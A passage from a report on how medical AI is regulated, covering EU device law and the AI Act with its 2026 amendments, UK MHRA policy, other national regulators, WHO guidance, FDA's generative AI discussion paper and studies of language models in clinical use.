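The evaluation must show a clinical benefit, but MDCG accepts that the benefit of diagnostic software may be accurate information about the patient. A CE mark is therefore weak evidence that a product improves patient outcomes. This helps explain why so many products in the Dutch radiology surveys had no peer-reviewed evidence.

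Hospitals also see little of the evidence, because manufacturers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. For image-reading software in class IIa or IIb, a European hospital may find less public information than an American hospital would, even though the US summaries often give little detail.

### Notified bodies

National authorities in the EU designate and supervise around 50 notified bodies for medical devices. A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical files, including the clinical evaluation. It reads the file for every class III device, but only a sample of files in classes IIa and IIb. A company with several similar image-reading products in these lower classes could therefore get a certificate before anyone outside the company has read the full file for each one.

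Each manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, which creates a conflict of interest. Supervision by national authorities and unannounced audits reduce this conflict but don't remove it. Manufacturers mostly complain about cost and delay. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments* (2026) describes new EU rules on quotations, timelines and recertification, though notified bodies doubt they have the staff to comply. The rules on quotations and timelines will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027.

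Some older software is still on sale without this review. If it was in class I under the previous law and Rule 11 moved it to a higher class, its maker may have until 31 December 2028 to get a certificate. To qualify, the maker must have declared conformity before the new regulation applied, met the 2024 deadlines for applying to a notified body, and made no significant changes to the product's design or purpose.

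### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI in all industries. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. In practice, this includes most AI devices in class IIa or above.

| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems |
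|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data | Sound clinical data, but no specific rules for training data | Relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, with checks for bias |
| Records of use | No general duty to log each operation | Automatic logs of events |
| Human control | Design that reduces errors by users | Design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
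| Accuracy | Reliable performance for the intended use | Accuracy figures in the instructions, and resistance to attacks such as tampering with training data |
| Hospitals | Few direct duties | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a sepsis alert or an image reader, so makers have to decide what accuracy is good enough and justify it to the notified body.

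A hospital that builds an alert for its own patients can avoid most of these requirements. EU device law exempts products that a hospital makes and uses itself from notified-body review if the hospital meets certain conditions. For example, it must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. Because the alert would not need notified-body review, it would not normally be high-risk under the AI Act. The EU already has something like the separate regime that Scott Gottlieb wants for American academic hospitals.

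A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes triaging emergency patients, so a triage product could be high-risk even if it is not a medical device.

Since 2 August 2026, companies whose AI talks to people have had to make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. This applies to products in every risk class. A European version of Dora would need to tell patients at the start of the call that it is AI.

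### How MDCG 2025-6 fits the two laws together

*MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025) answers questions about medical devices that also fall under the AI Act. MDCG wrote it jointly with the AI Board, a body of national representatives that advises on the Act, and the Commission published it on 19 June 2025. It is not binding, but notified bodies are likely to follow it.

According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a product's high-risk status under the AI Act does not change its class under device law. A maker can build the AI Act's controls into its existing quality system, technical file, conformity assessment and surveillance system, provided that it still meets both sets of requirements in full. For example, the maker of an image reader could add a section on training data to its technical file instead of creating a second one.

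Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* that the guidance also covers changes a maker plans in advance. Under the AI Act, a change that the maker described at the first assessment does not trigger a new assessment. The guidance predates the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, so the current dates are those in the amended law.

### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

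The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. For medical devices, these are the important dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicated duties makers can skip |
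| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices, a year later than first planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I but left medical devices in Section A, so the Act still applies directly to them. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B.

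The Commission may relax a duplicated requirement only if device law gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. This power covers the requirements for the system itself and most of the maker's duties, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the Commission's measure within three months.

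The rules favour products already on sale. A company that first sells an image reader in July 2028 can keep selling that model after 2 August 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches in September 2028 must comply from the first sale. The first company would then have a reason to postpone a major improvement, even though the technology may need updates to stay accurate. The 2030 deadline limits this advantage for systems intended for public authorities, but the amended article does not make clear whether public hospitals count.

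Notified bodies already designated for devices can assess the AI requirements for now, if their designation covered the necessary independence and competence. Where device law provides for a single application, they can use it to seek designation under both device and AI law. The application must name the kinds of AI they want to assess, with separate codes for images, text, structured data and generative AI. If authorities process the applications slowly, makers could face a shortage of qualified reviewers when the duties begin.

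Several smaller changes also affect medical AI. Small and medium-sized companies can submit a simplified technical file, which notified bodies must accept. Under the AI Act's rules, makers can test high-risk devices in real conditions before sale, although device law on clinical investigations still applies. They can also, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Hospitals must help their staff understand AI but do not have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

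### Do the two laws duplicate each other?

Manufacturers wanted the AI Act's requirements to apply to them only through medical device law. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the trade association MedTech Europe argues that the maker of cancer pathology software already has to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association believes a separate conformity process for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check.

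Under the AI Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements during the device assessment, so the maker does not go through a separate process. Much of the required paperwork still overlaps, because both the AI Act and EU medical device law require risk management, a quality system, technical documentation and monitoring. A company may need lawyers and engineers to establish that one document satisfies both.

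The argument for keeping both laws is that device law covers some AI risks only in general terms. The Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency, and concludes that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it. The argument is strongest for training data. A notified body can already ask how a maker chose its training scans, but the Medical Device Regulation sets no specific standard for judging that choice. The AI Act at least requires representative data and a check for bias, though "sufficiently representative" leaves a lot to judgement.

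Comparing the duties one at a time is the best way to settle the dispute. Device law probably gives equivalent protection on quality systems and much of risk management, but probably not on training data or automatic logs. The Commission's measure, due in August 2027, requires roughly this comparison, so it should be more informative than either side's general claims.

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records members' argument that AI Act obligations could be less stringent for products that already have their own safety laws. According to MedTech Europe, Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into those laws, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements has prevailed so far. The association now sees the revision of device law as its next opportunity.

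### The proposed revision of device law

The Commission published that revision on 16 December 2025 as COM(2025) 1023, after an evaluation of the current law that began in 2024, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. Three of its proposals matter most for AI:

- It would rewrite some classification rules, as set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), and put some software in lower classes.
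- It would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews.
- It would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which would make device law the main framework, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

The first proposal, a change to Rule 11, could remove two sets of checks. A product that drops from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, and it would usually stop being high-risk under the AI Act as well.

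Whether the third proposal would weaken protection depends on what replaces the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices would need a similar obligation and deadline to avoid a gap in protection.

Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the Commission's proposal and added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November. A vote in favour would not change the law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Until they do, the current Rule 11 and the dates in the Omnibus still apply.

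### Device law in the UK

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implement older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The UK has no separate statute for medical AI, and the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) treats AI devices as a subset of software devices.

Great Britain also accepts devices with a valid CE mark, and the MHRA has proposed to continue this arrangement indefinitely. A manufacturer with an EU certificate for its image reader can therefore register the product with the MHRA and sell it in Great Britain without a second certificate.

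The old directives put much more software in class I than Rule 11 does. For a class I product, the maker writes a technical file and a clinical evaluation, declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. No outside body examines the evidence before sale, and registration is not MHRA approval. The maker also chooses the class, so a mistaken or optimistic choice of class I avoids the outside review that might have caught the error. The MHRA can challenge the classification later if it notices the problem.

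Self-declaration is reasonable for software that could do little harm, since reviewing all of it would take reviewers away from riskier products. It is harder to defend for a product like Dora, which can miss patients who need a clinician. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, but the 2002 classification rules still apply. NHS buyers can ask for more than the law requires, including the safety cases under DCB0129 and DCB0160.

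### The AI Airlock

The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024 as a regulatory sandbox in which companies, regulators and NHS specialists work out how the rules apply to a difficult product before it reaches the market. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product.

The pilot included a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report, a language-model system from Automedica that answers questions from clinical guidelines, a Lenus Health model that predicts risks for people with chronic lung disease, and a service from Newton's Tree that monitors AI in hospitals. The work concentrated on three problems:

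- **Invented statements.** Basing a language model's answers on approved documents can reduce errors, but makers and regulators also need an agreed way to define, count and grade the errors that remain.
- **Explanations.** An explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help a clinician decide whether to trust a result, so makers need to test explanations with the people who will use them.
- **Monitoring.** A maker often can't see how its product performs in a hospital unless the hospital shares data on what happened to patients.

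These lessons are useful for writing guidance but are weak evidence about the products' safety, because the pilot was small, the participants had volunteered, and much of the testing took place outside routine care. A second group of products, selected in 2025, included tools for clinical note-taking and cancer diagnosis.

### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group with no statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, an ophthalmologist and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair.

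The Commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses (MHRA, 2026). Of those who answered the question about the current framework, 73% judged it insufficient to ensure that AI in healthcare is safe and performs well. Because people chose whether to respond and could skip any question, this figure does not estimate what the public or the health professions think. The Commission also used national polling and workshops with 78 members of the public, and it noted that people's views became more nuanced when they discussed real examples.

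Most healthcare professionals, healthcare providers and companies wanted "significant reform" rather than a "complete overhaul". Among patients and the public, 34% wanted reform and 35% wanted an overhaul. Respondents broadly agreed that responsibility should be shared, but they disagreed on whether the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer should be liable when AI contributes to harm.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The best known is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision with tight limits, and its maker would have to show that it is safe and performs well in real use before getting fuller authorisation.

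The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance makes them policy but does not change the law:

| Recommendation | What it would do | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | Let new models into limited, supervised use first | The 2002 regulations still govern sale |
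| Shared responsibility | Give makers, hospitals and clinicians clearer duties | Existing liability law decides who pays for harm |
| Readiness tools | Help hospitals judge whether they can use AI safely | The NHS can issue these without new legislation |
| Continuous monitoring | Follow each device's performance throughout its life | Existing surveillance duties apply |
| Public safety information | Let anyone look up a device's safety record, including incidents | No new legal right to this information |
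| Fines and stronger enforcement | Let the MHRA act more decisively against makers | The MHRA still relies on its existing powers |

The MHRA therefore cannot currently fine a company for ignoring the recommendations, and a company cannot cite them as grounds for refusing an MHRA notice. Ministers can amend the device regulations through secondary legislation, which is quicker than a new Act of Parliament but still needs drafting and Parliament's approval.

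Unlike a single approval, staged authorisation would produce evidence from live use before a product spreads to hundreds of hospitals. The Epic sepsis model shows why that early evidence matters. But supervision takes staff, and NHS trusts already have few clinical safety officers. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to implement and monitor AI at scale. The scheme also needs clear criteria for moving a product up a stage or withdrawing its authorisation. Otherwise, a product could stay in supervised use indefinitely without good evidence.

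### Six other countries

Regulators elsewhere also sort devices by risk, but they differ in how they treat AI. The table uses the regulators' own rules and guidance:

| Country and regulator | Check before sale | Main provision for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: Health Canada | Licence for classes II to IV | 2025 guidance on evidence for machine-learning devices, including plans for later changes |
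| Australia: Therapeutic Goods Administration | Makers self-certify most class I devices; higher classes need certification, often from an overseas body | General software rules, with an exemption for some decision support that does not analyse images or signals |
| Singapore: Health Sciences Authority | Registration for classes B to D, with shorter routes for products approved abroad | Life-cycle guidance on software with a part on AI; separate 2021 good-practice guidelines for developers and hospitals |
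| Japan: Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, with its review agency PMDA | Certification or approval for classes II to IV | Approval of planned changes in advance, and a two-stage approval route for software |
| South Korea: Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Certification or approval for classes 2 to 4 | Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 2025, and guidance on generative AI devices |
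| China: National Medical Products Administration | Registration for classes II and III | 2021 classification rules and 2022 review guidance specific to AI |

China is unusual in considering how well established an algorithm is when classifying software. Under its 2021 rules, software that helps clinicians make decisions, for example by identifying lesions or suggesting a diagnosis, goes into class III if its algorithm is new to medical use. Image-reading software that needs a 510(k) in the United States and a class IIa or IIb certificate in the EU could therefore require China's most demanding review.

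Japan's two-stage route resembles the UK's proposed staged authorisation. A maker can get a first approval on limited evidence but must then confirm the product's clinical value in use. The UK could learn from how often Japanese products complete the second stage.

A manufacturer can reuse much of its evidence across these countries, especially its engineering records and hazard analysis. Results from tests on patients are harder to reuse, because diseases, equipment and access to care differ between countries.

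### The World Health Organization's considerations

Many countries have no regulator with the staff to review medical AI. The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* in October 2023, partly with these countries in mind. It covers six areas:

1. **Documentation and transparency.** Developers record the intended purpose, the data and each important decision, so others can trace how they built the product.
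2. **Risk management over the whole life cycle.** This includes cybersecurity and changes after release.
3. **Intended use and validation.** Developers describe their training data and test the product on independent data that represent the intended patients and setting.
4. **Data quality.** Developers check before release whether problems in the data could make the product harmful or unfair.
5. **Privacy and data protection.** Developers consider the laws of each country early in the design.
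6. **Engagement and collaboration.** Regulators, developers, clinicians and patients talk to each other throughout.

WHO grades its advice on clinical evidence by risk. It regards randomised trials as the gold standard for comparing clinical performance and considers them suitable for the highest-risk tools. For other tools, it suggests prospective studies in real use with a relevant comparison group. It also suggests monitoring high-risk products more intensely for a period after release. This advice is more demanding than US practice, where most AI devices reach the market on the basis of retrospective tests.

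The document is more useful as a list of questions for a regulator that relies on another country's approval than as a ready-made law, because it is not binding and sets no thresholds. For example, a health ministry considering a chest X-ray reader with a CE mark could ask whether the test patients included people with tuberculosis and HIV, and whether the software works with the older machines in its district hospitals. A European notified body would have had no reason to ask either question if the maker intended the product only for European hospitals.

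### Stages covered

| Law or document | Who does the work | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Maker and notified body | 1 to 5 and 7, with user information for 6 | Specific rules for training data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from August 2028 | Maker, notified body and hospital | 1 to 3 and 5 to 7 | Whether patients fare better |
| MDCG 2025-6 | Maker and notified body | As the two EU laws | Binding force |
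| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Maker, with an approved body above class I | 1 to 5 and 7 | Outside review of class I software, and rules specific to AI |
| UK National Commission's recommendations | MHRA, NHS, makers and clinicians | 4 to 7 | Legal force |
| WHO's regulatory considerations | Regulators and developers | 1 to 5 and 7 | Thresholds and binding force |

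## Competency tests and rules for generative AI

Most rules for selling medical devices assume that testers can choose representative inputs and mark each output right or wrong. This works for an image reader that takes a scan and returns a score, but less well for generative AI, which creates new images or text, such as a chatbot's answers to patients' questions.

### Why free text is harder to test

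A patient talking to a telephone assistant can mention anything, in any order, so no test set can cover every conversation. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 test calls about urgent eye problems and misses none. The upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, so it could miss about 300 urgent problems in 100,000 such calls. This limit holds only if the test calls are a random sample of real calls, and exam questions are not such a sample.

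The answers to the same question also vary. If a model answers a dosing question correctly 95% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably record a pass. But if ten patients ask it, the chance that they all get the right answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Grading is harder too, because two good summaries of a consultation may not share a single sentence. A summary can also read well but be wrong, as in the example from Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, of a tool that adds a diagnosis nobody discussed.

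Many of these products run on a general-purpose model from another company. The device maker may not know what data the model was trained on, so it can't rule out that the data included the test questions. The other company can also update the model while the device maker's own code stays the same. A version record kept under IEC 62304 would not show such an update unless the device maker had arranged to be notified of it.

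### FDA's discussion paper

FDA addressed these problems on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions. FDA describes it as a discussion paper that proposes no policy or evidence requirements, and leaves open whether acting on the ideas would require new legal powers. The paper applies only to devices, so it does not cover software that qualifies for the decision-support exclusion.

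The US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative ones. The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), cites UpDoc's language-model product, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Both could be true, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational front end to a fixed protocol, and FDA may not count such a product as a generative device.

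FDA's proposed risk framework has two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring lists its four positions in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026):

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for a future heart attack.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care.
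3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

FDA would judge output by what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). FDA would also take into account how a whole conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general facts can end in instructions. It is considering placing measurements and laboratory results higher on the harm axis, because users often can't check them.

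Three products might be placed on the axes as follows. The placements are illustrative, although FDA also puts poison ivy treatment low on the harm axis.

| Product | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that recommends a cream for a poison ivy rash | Directs action | Limited: the rash lasts longer |
| A tool that drafts a diagnostic mammogram report for a radiologist to check and sign | Acts under supervision | Serious: a missed cancer |
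| A version of Dora, built on a language model, that discharges cataract patients | Acts alone | Severe: an untreated eye infection can destroy sight |

If a clinician reviewed every call before discharge, this version of Dora would move to the supervised position with no change to its code. But a clinician who approved 80 calls in ten minutes would not really be supervising, so FDA would need to know how the review works in practice.

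*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the framework to ISO 14971, with independence corresponding to the probability of harm and consequences to its severity. Independence corresponds only roughly to probability, because a tool that acts alone can leave fewer errors than a supervised one. If a supervised tool is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians catch 80% of the errors, errors remain in 1% of cases. A tool that acts alone and is wrong in 0.5% of cases leaves half as many. The framework is therefore most useful before anyone knows the error rates, for deciding how much evidence to demand.

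### Examining software like a doctor

FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI, with two steps before sale. This is similar to how doctors are assessed. Instead of being tested on every case they might meet, they sit exams, practise under supervision and face reassessment later.

The first step is benchmarking, which means testing the product outside patient care on a standard set of tasks. Innolitics lists ten elements, including:

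- recognising an emergency and escalating it
- staying within the intended use
- admitting uncertainty
- asking the right follow-up questions
- calculating doses
- giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question
- working equally well for people with different accents and levels of literacy

Refusing too many reasonable requests also counts as a failure. The maker would choose the elements that fit the product's use and risk, and set the pass criteria in advance. It would test the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, because the maker's instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves. Graders, including any language model used as a grader, should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer.

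To test the new Dora, someone might play a patient who mentions near the end of a call that her sight has been getting worse since yesterday, but says it is probably nothing. The test would measure whether the assistant escalates the problem, and how quickly.

The second step is clinical confirmation, for which FDA suggests five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. Run the product on past inputs from real patients.
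2. Run it silently alongside normal care.
3. Have trained actors consult it.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

The pass mark might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice", a phrase quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Even after FDA decides whether to use generalists or specialists, the comparison needs care. A doctor and a chatbot might each mishandle 5 cases in 100, but the chatbot would be much more dangerous, despite its equal score, if all five of its mishandled cases were emergencies.

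FDA also suggests it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly supports this because a study before sale covers only one version of a changing product. That is true, but patients would bear the extra risk in the meantime, and monitoring finds only the harm that someone records. A patient whom Dora wrongly discharged might go to a different hospital, and Dora's maker might never hear about it. Lenz notes that FDA has accepted this kind of trade-off in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

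When a device uses another company's model, FDA suggests a voluntary "master file". The model's developer would confidentially give FDA details such as the model's training data sources, known failures and commitments about updates, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to a drug-capsule supplier that gives FDA its recipe but keeps it from the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and developers have little incentive to submit one unless their customers insist.

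### Responses to the paper

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*, and the advice varied widely.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing products on them. It argues that two makers could otherwise describe similar products differently. It also objects to sharp boundaries because a maker might design its product around them instead of the risk. It wants the axes to guide how much evidence a maker needs, without becoming a second system of risk classes.

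The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because a general label could suggest that software has human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to escalate. The objection is a good one. A doctor who passes an exam on heart disease will usually also notice that a patient is confused or frightened, but it is much less safe to assume this of software that passes. The disagreement may be small in practice, because FDA's ten elements already include many of these tasks and makers would choose among the elements by intended use.

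In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington notes that FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the framework's grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I to III. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Lenz adds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, and that FDA has not explained how makers should write the design requirements that pass criteria would come from.

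Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, FDA regulates medical products while the states license doctors, so software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself could fall under both. Lenz thinks the testing before sale is compatible with existing processes but some of the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that, before the paper, the trade group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market.

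RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026. Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, said the UK was "moving from policy into practice" through the AI Airlock, and called for close collaboration with the FDA (*UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026)). The MHRA's strategy for 2030 includes wider recognition of decisions by trusted regulators, including the FDA. A competency test designed in the United States could therefore eventually affect which products NHS patients encounter.

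### Ambient scribes in the UK

Ambient scribes are probably the most familiar generative product in clinics. The MHRA's 2026 guidance exempts those whose makers intend them only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the MHRA's advice that users of these products should still "carefully consider what information and practices are needed to ensure safe deployment".

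An exempt scribe can still cause harm. Suppose 2% of draft notes contain an important error, such as a missing allergy. A clinician with 125 consultations a week would then receive an average of 10 faulty drafts every four weeks. If the clinician catches 80% of them, two faulty notes enter the records in that time. If the clinician gets used to good drafts and catches only half, five do. The clinician's review is therefore the main safeguard, and a hospital needs evidence that it works.

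NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes sets several requirements that apply whether or not the product is a medical device, including the DCB0129 and DCB0160 safety cases. The product must also meet the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a national checklist covering clinical safety, data protection, security, interoperability and usability. The hospital has to complete a data protection impact assessment, which matters because the product processes whole consultations. It should also train staff to check the output and should monitor errors after launch.

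NHS England and the MHRA have differed on whether software that summarises is a medical device. NHS England's 2025 guidance considered a product that uses generative AI to summarise likely to be a device, and one that only transcribes probably not. Under the MHRA's later guidance, simple summarising falls outside device law. The MHRA's view should prevail on the legal question because the MHRA enforces device law, but NHS England can still make device registration a condition of purchase. A buyer should therefore check NHS England's current requirements and the maker's exact claims.

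Evidence of benefit from AI scribes is modest so far. In a 2025 randomised trial at UCLA Health, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to usual practice. Doctors assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no statistically significant difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies with both.

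### WHO's guidance on large multimodal models

WHO published separate guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024. These general-purpose models accept one or more kinds of input, such as text and images, and can produce several kinds of output. WHO considers five uses: diagnosis and clinical care, patients' own use, administrative work, education, and research including drug development.

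It divides more than 40 recommendations among developers, governments and the organisations that deploy the models. Developers should involve patients and clinicians from the early stages and design models for well-defined tasks. Governments should assign a regulator to assess and approve models intended for health care. Once a model is deployed on a large scale, independent third parties should audit it and publish the results, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

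The guidance is not binding and sets no pass mark. Its most useful addition is its attention to the company that builds the underlying model, because device law mostly puts duties on the maker of the finished product, who may be unable to inspect or fix the model.

### TRIPOD-LLM and CHART

In 2025, Jack Gallifant and colleagues published the reporting guideline TRIPOD-LLM in *Nature Medicine*. It extends TRIPOD+AI to studies that build, adapt or test language models for health care, including models that summarise notes or answer questions. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and researchers use those that fit their study's design and task. They should report which model and version they used, how they wrote the prompts, and how people judged the output. The guideline's developers intend to keep updating it.

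CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is narrower and covers studies of how well chatbots summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. A panel of 48 people settled its 12 items and 39 sub-items after a Delphi process with 531 participants. Authors should disclose the exact questions, the dates they asked them, and whether each question began a new conversation. These details matter because the model behind a chatbot can change over time, and earlier questions in a conversation can influence later answers.

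Both guidelines make studies easier to repeat, but a study that tests a chatbot on exam questions, with no patients or clinicians involved, could fully comply with either one.

### How far an exam score predicts safe use

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever method they normally would.

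| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important details when they described the problem, and some did not use a correct suggestion from the model. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with the models. The researchers also had a second language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were a poor predictor of the real participants' results. A maker that tests its product only on simulated conversations could therefore overestimate its safety.

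The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The participants also worked from written scenarios and were not ill themselves. Even so, a gap of 60 percentage points between a model alone and a person using it is a strong reason to test the two together.

A study of real consultations had better results. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible errors, across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it reported not feeling better, a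 difference that could be due to chance. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which made the underlying model, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

The way Penda introduced the tool also mattered, and no exam of the model could have measured that effect. Clinicians ignored many of the warnings at first, and the benefits came after Penda coached them and tracked their responses.

A poor exam score is a good reason to reject a product, because a model that gets the signs of sepsis wrong is unlikely to help anyone recognise it. Products that score well can move on to clinical confirmation, preferably with the people who will use them. Trained actors can test whether a chatbot asks sensible questions, but unlike many real patients, they know which facts matter.

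### Stages covered

| Document | Who uses it | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's discussion paper | Makers, model developers and FDA | 1, 3 to 5 and 7 | Legal force, pass marks and sample sizes |
| MHRA's guidance on scribes | Makers and buyers | 1, and whether 5 applies | A test of how accurate the notes are |
| NHS England's guidance on scribes | Suppliers and hospitals | 1, 6 and 7 | An agreed limit on errors |
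| WHO's guidance on large models | Governments, developers and deployers | 1, 2 and 5 to 7, with general advice on testing | Binding force and thresholds |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Authors of language-model studies | 2 and 3, and part of 4 | Any judgement of quality |
| CHART | Authors of studies of chatbot health advice | 3, and part of 4 | A requirement to test with real users |

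## Hospital checks and professional guidance

A product that has passed its maker's tests and reached the market may still perform badly on a particular hospital's patients. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said that anyone who wants to know whether AI works has to validate it "in the situation in which it's being used", according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). An industry coalition, an accreditor, several professional societies and the NHS have published guidance, most of it voluntary, on how hospitals should do this.

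### CHAI's two guides

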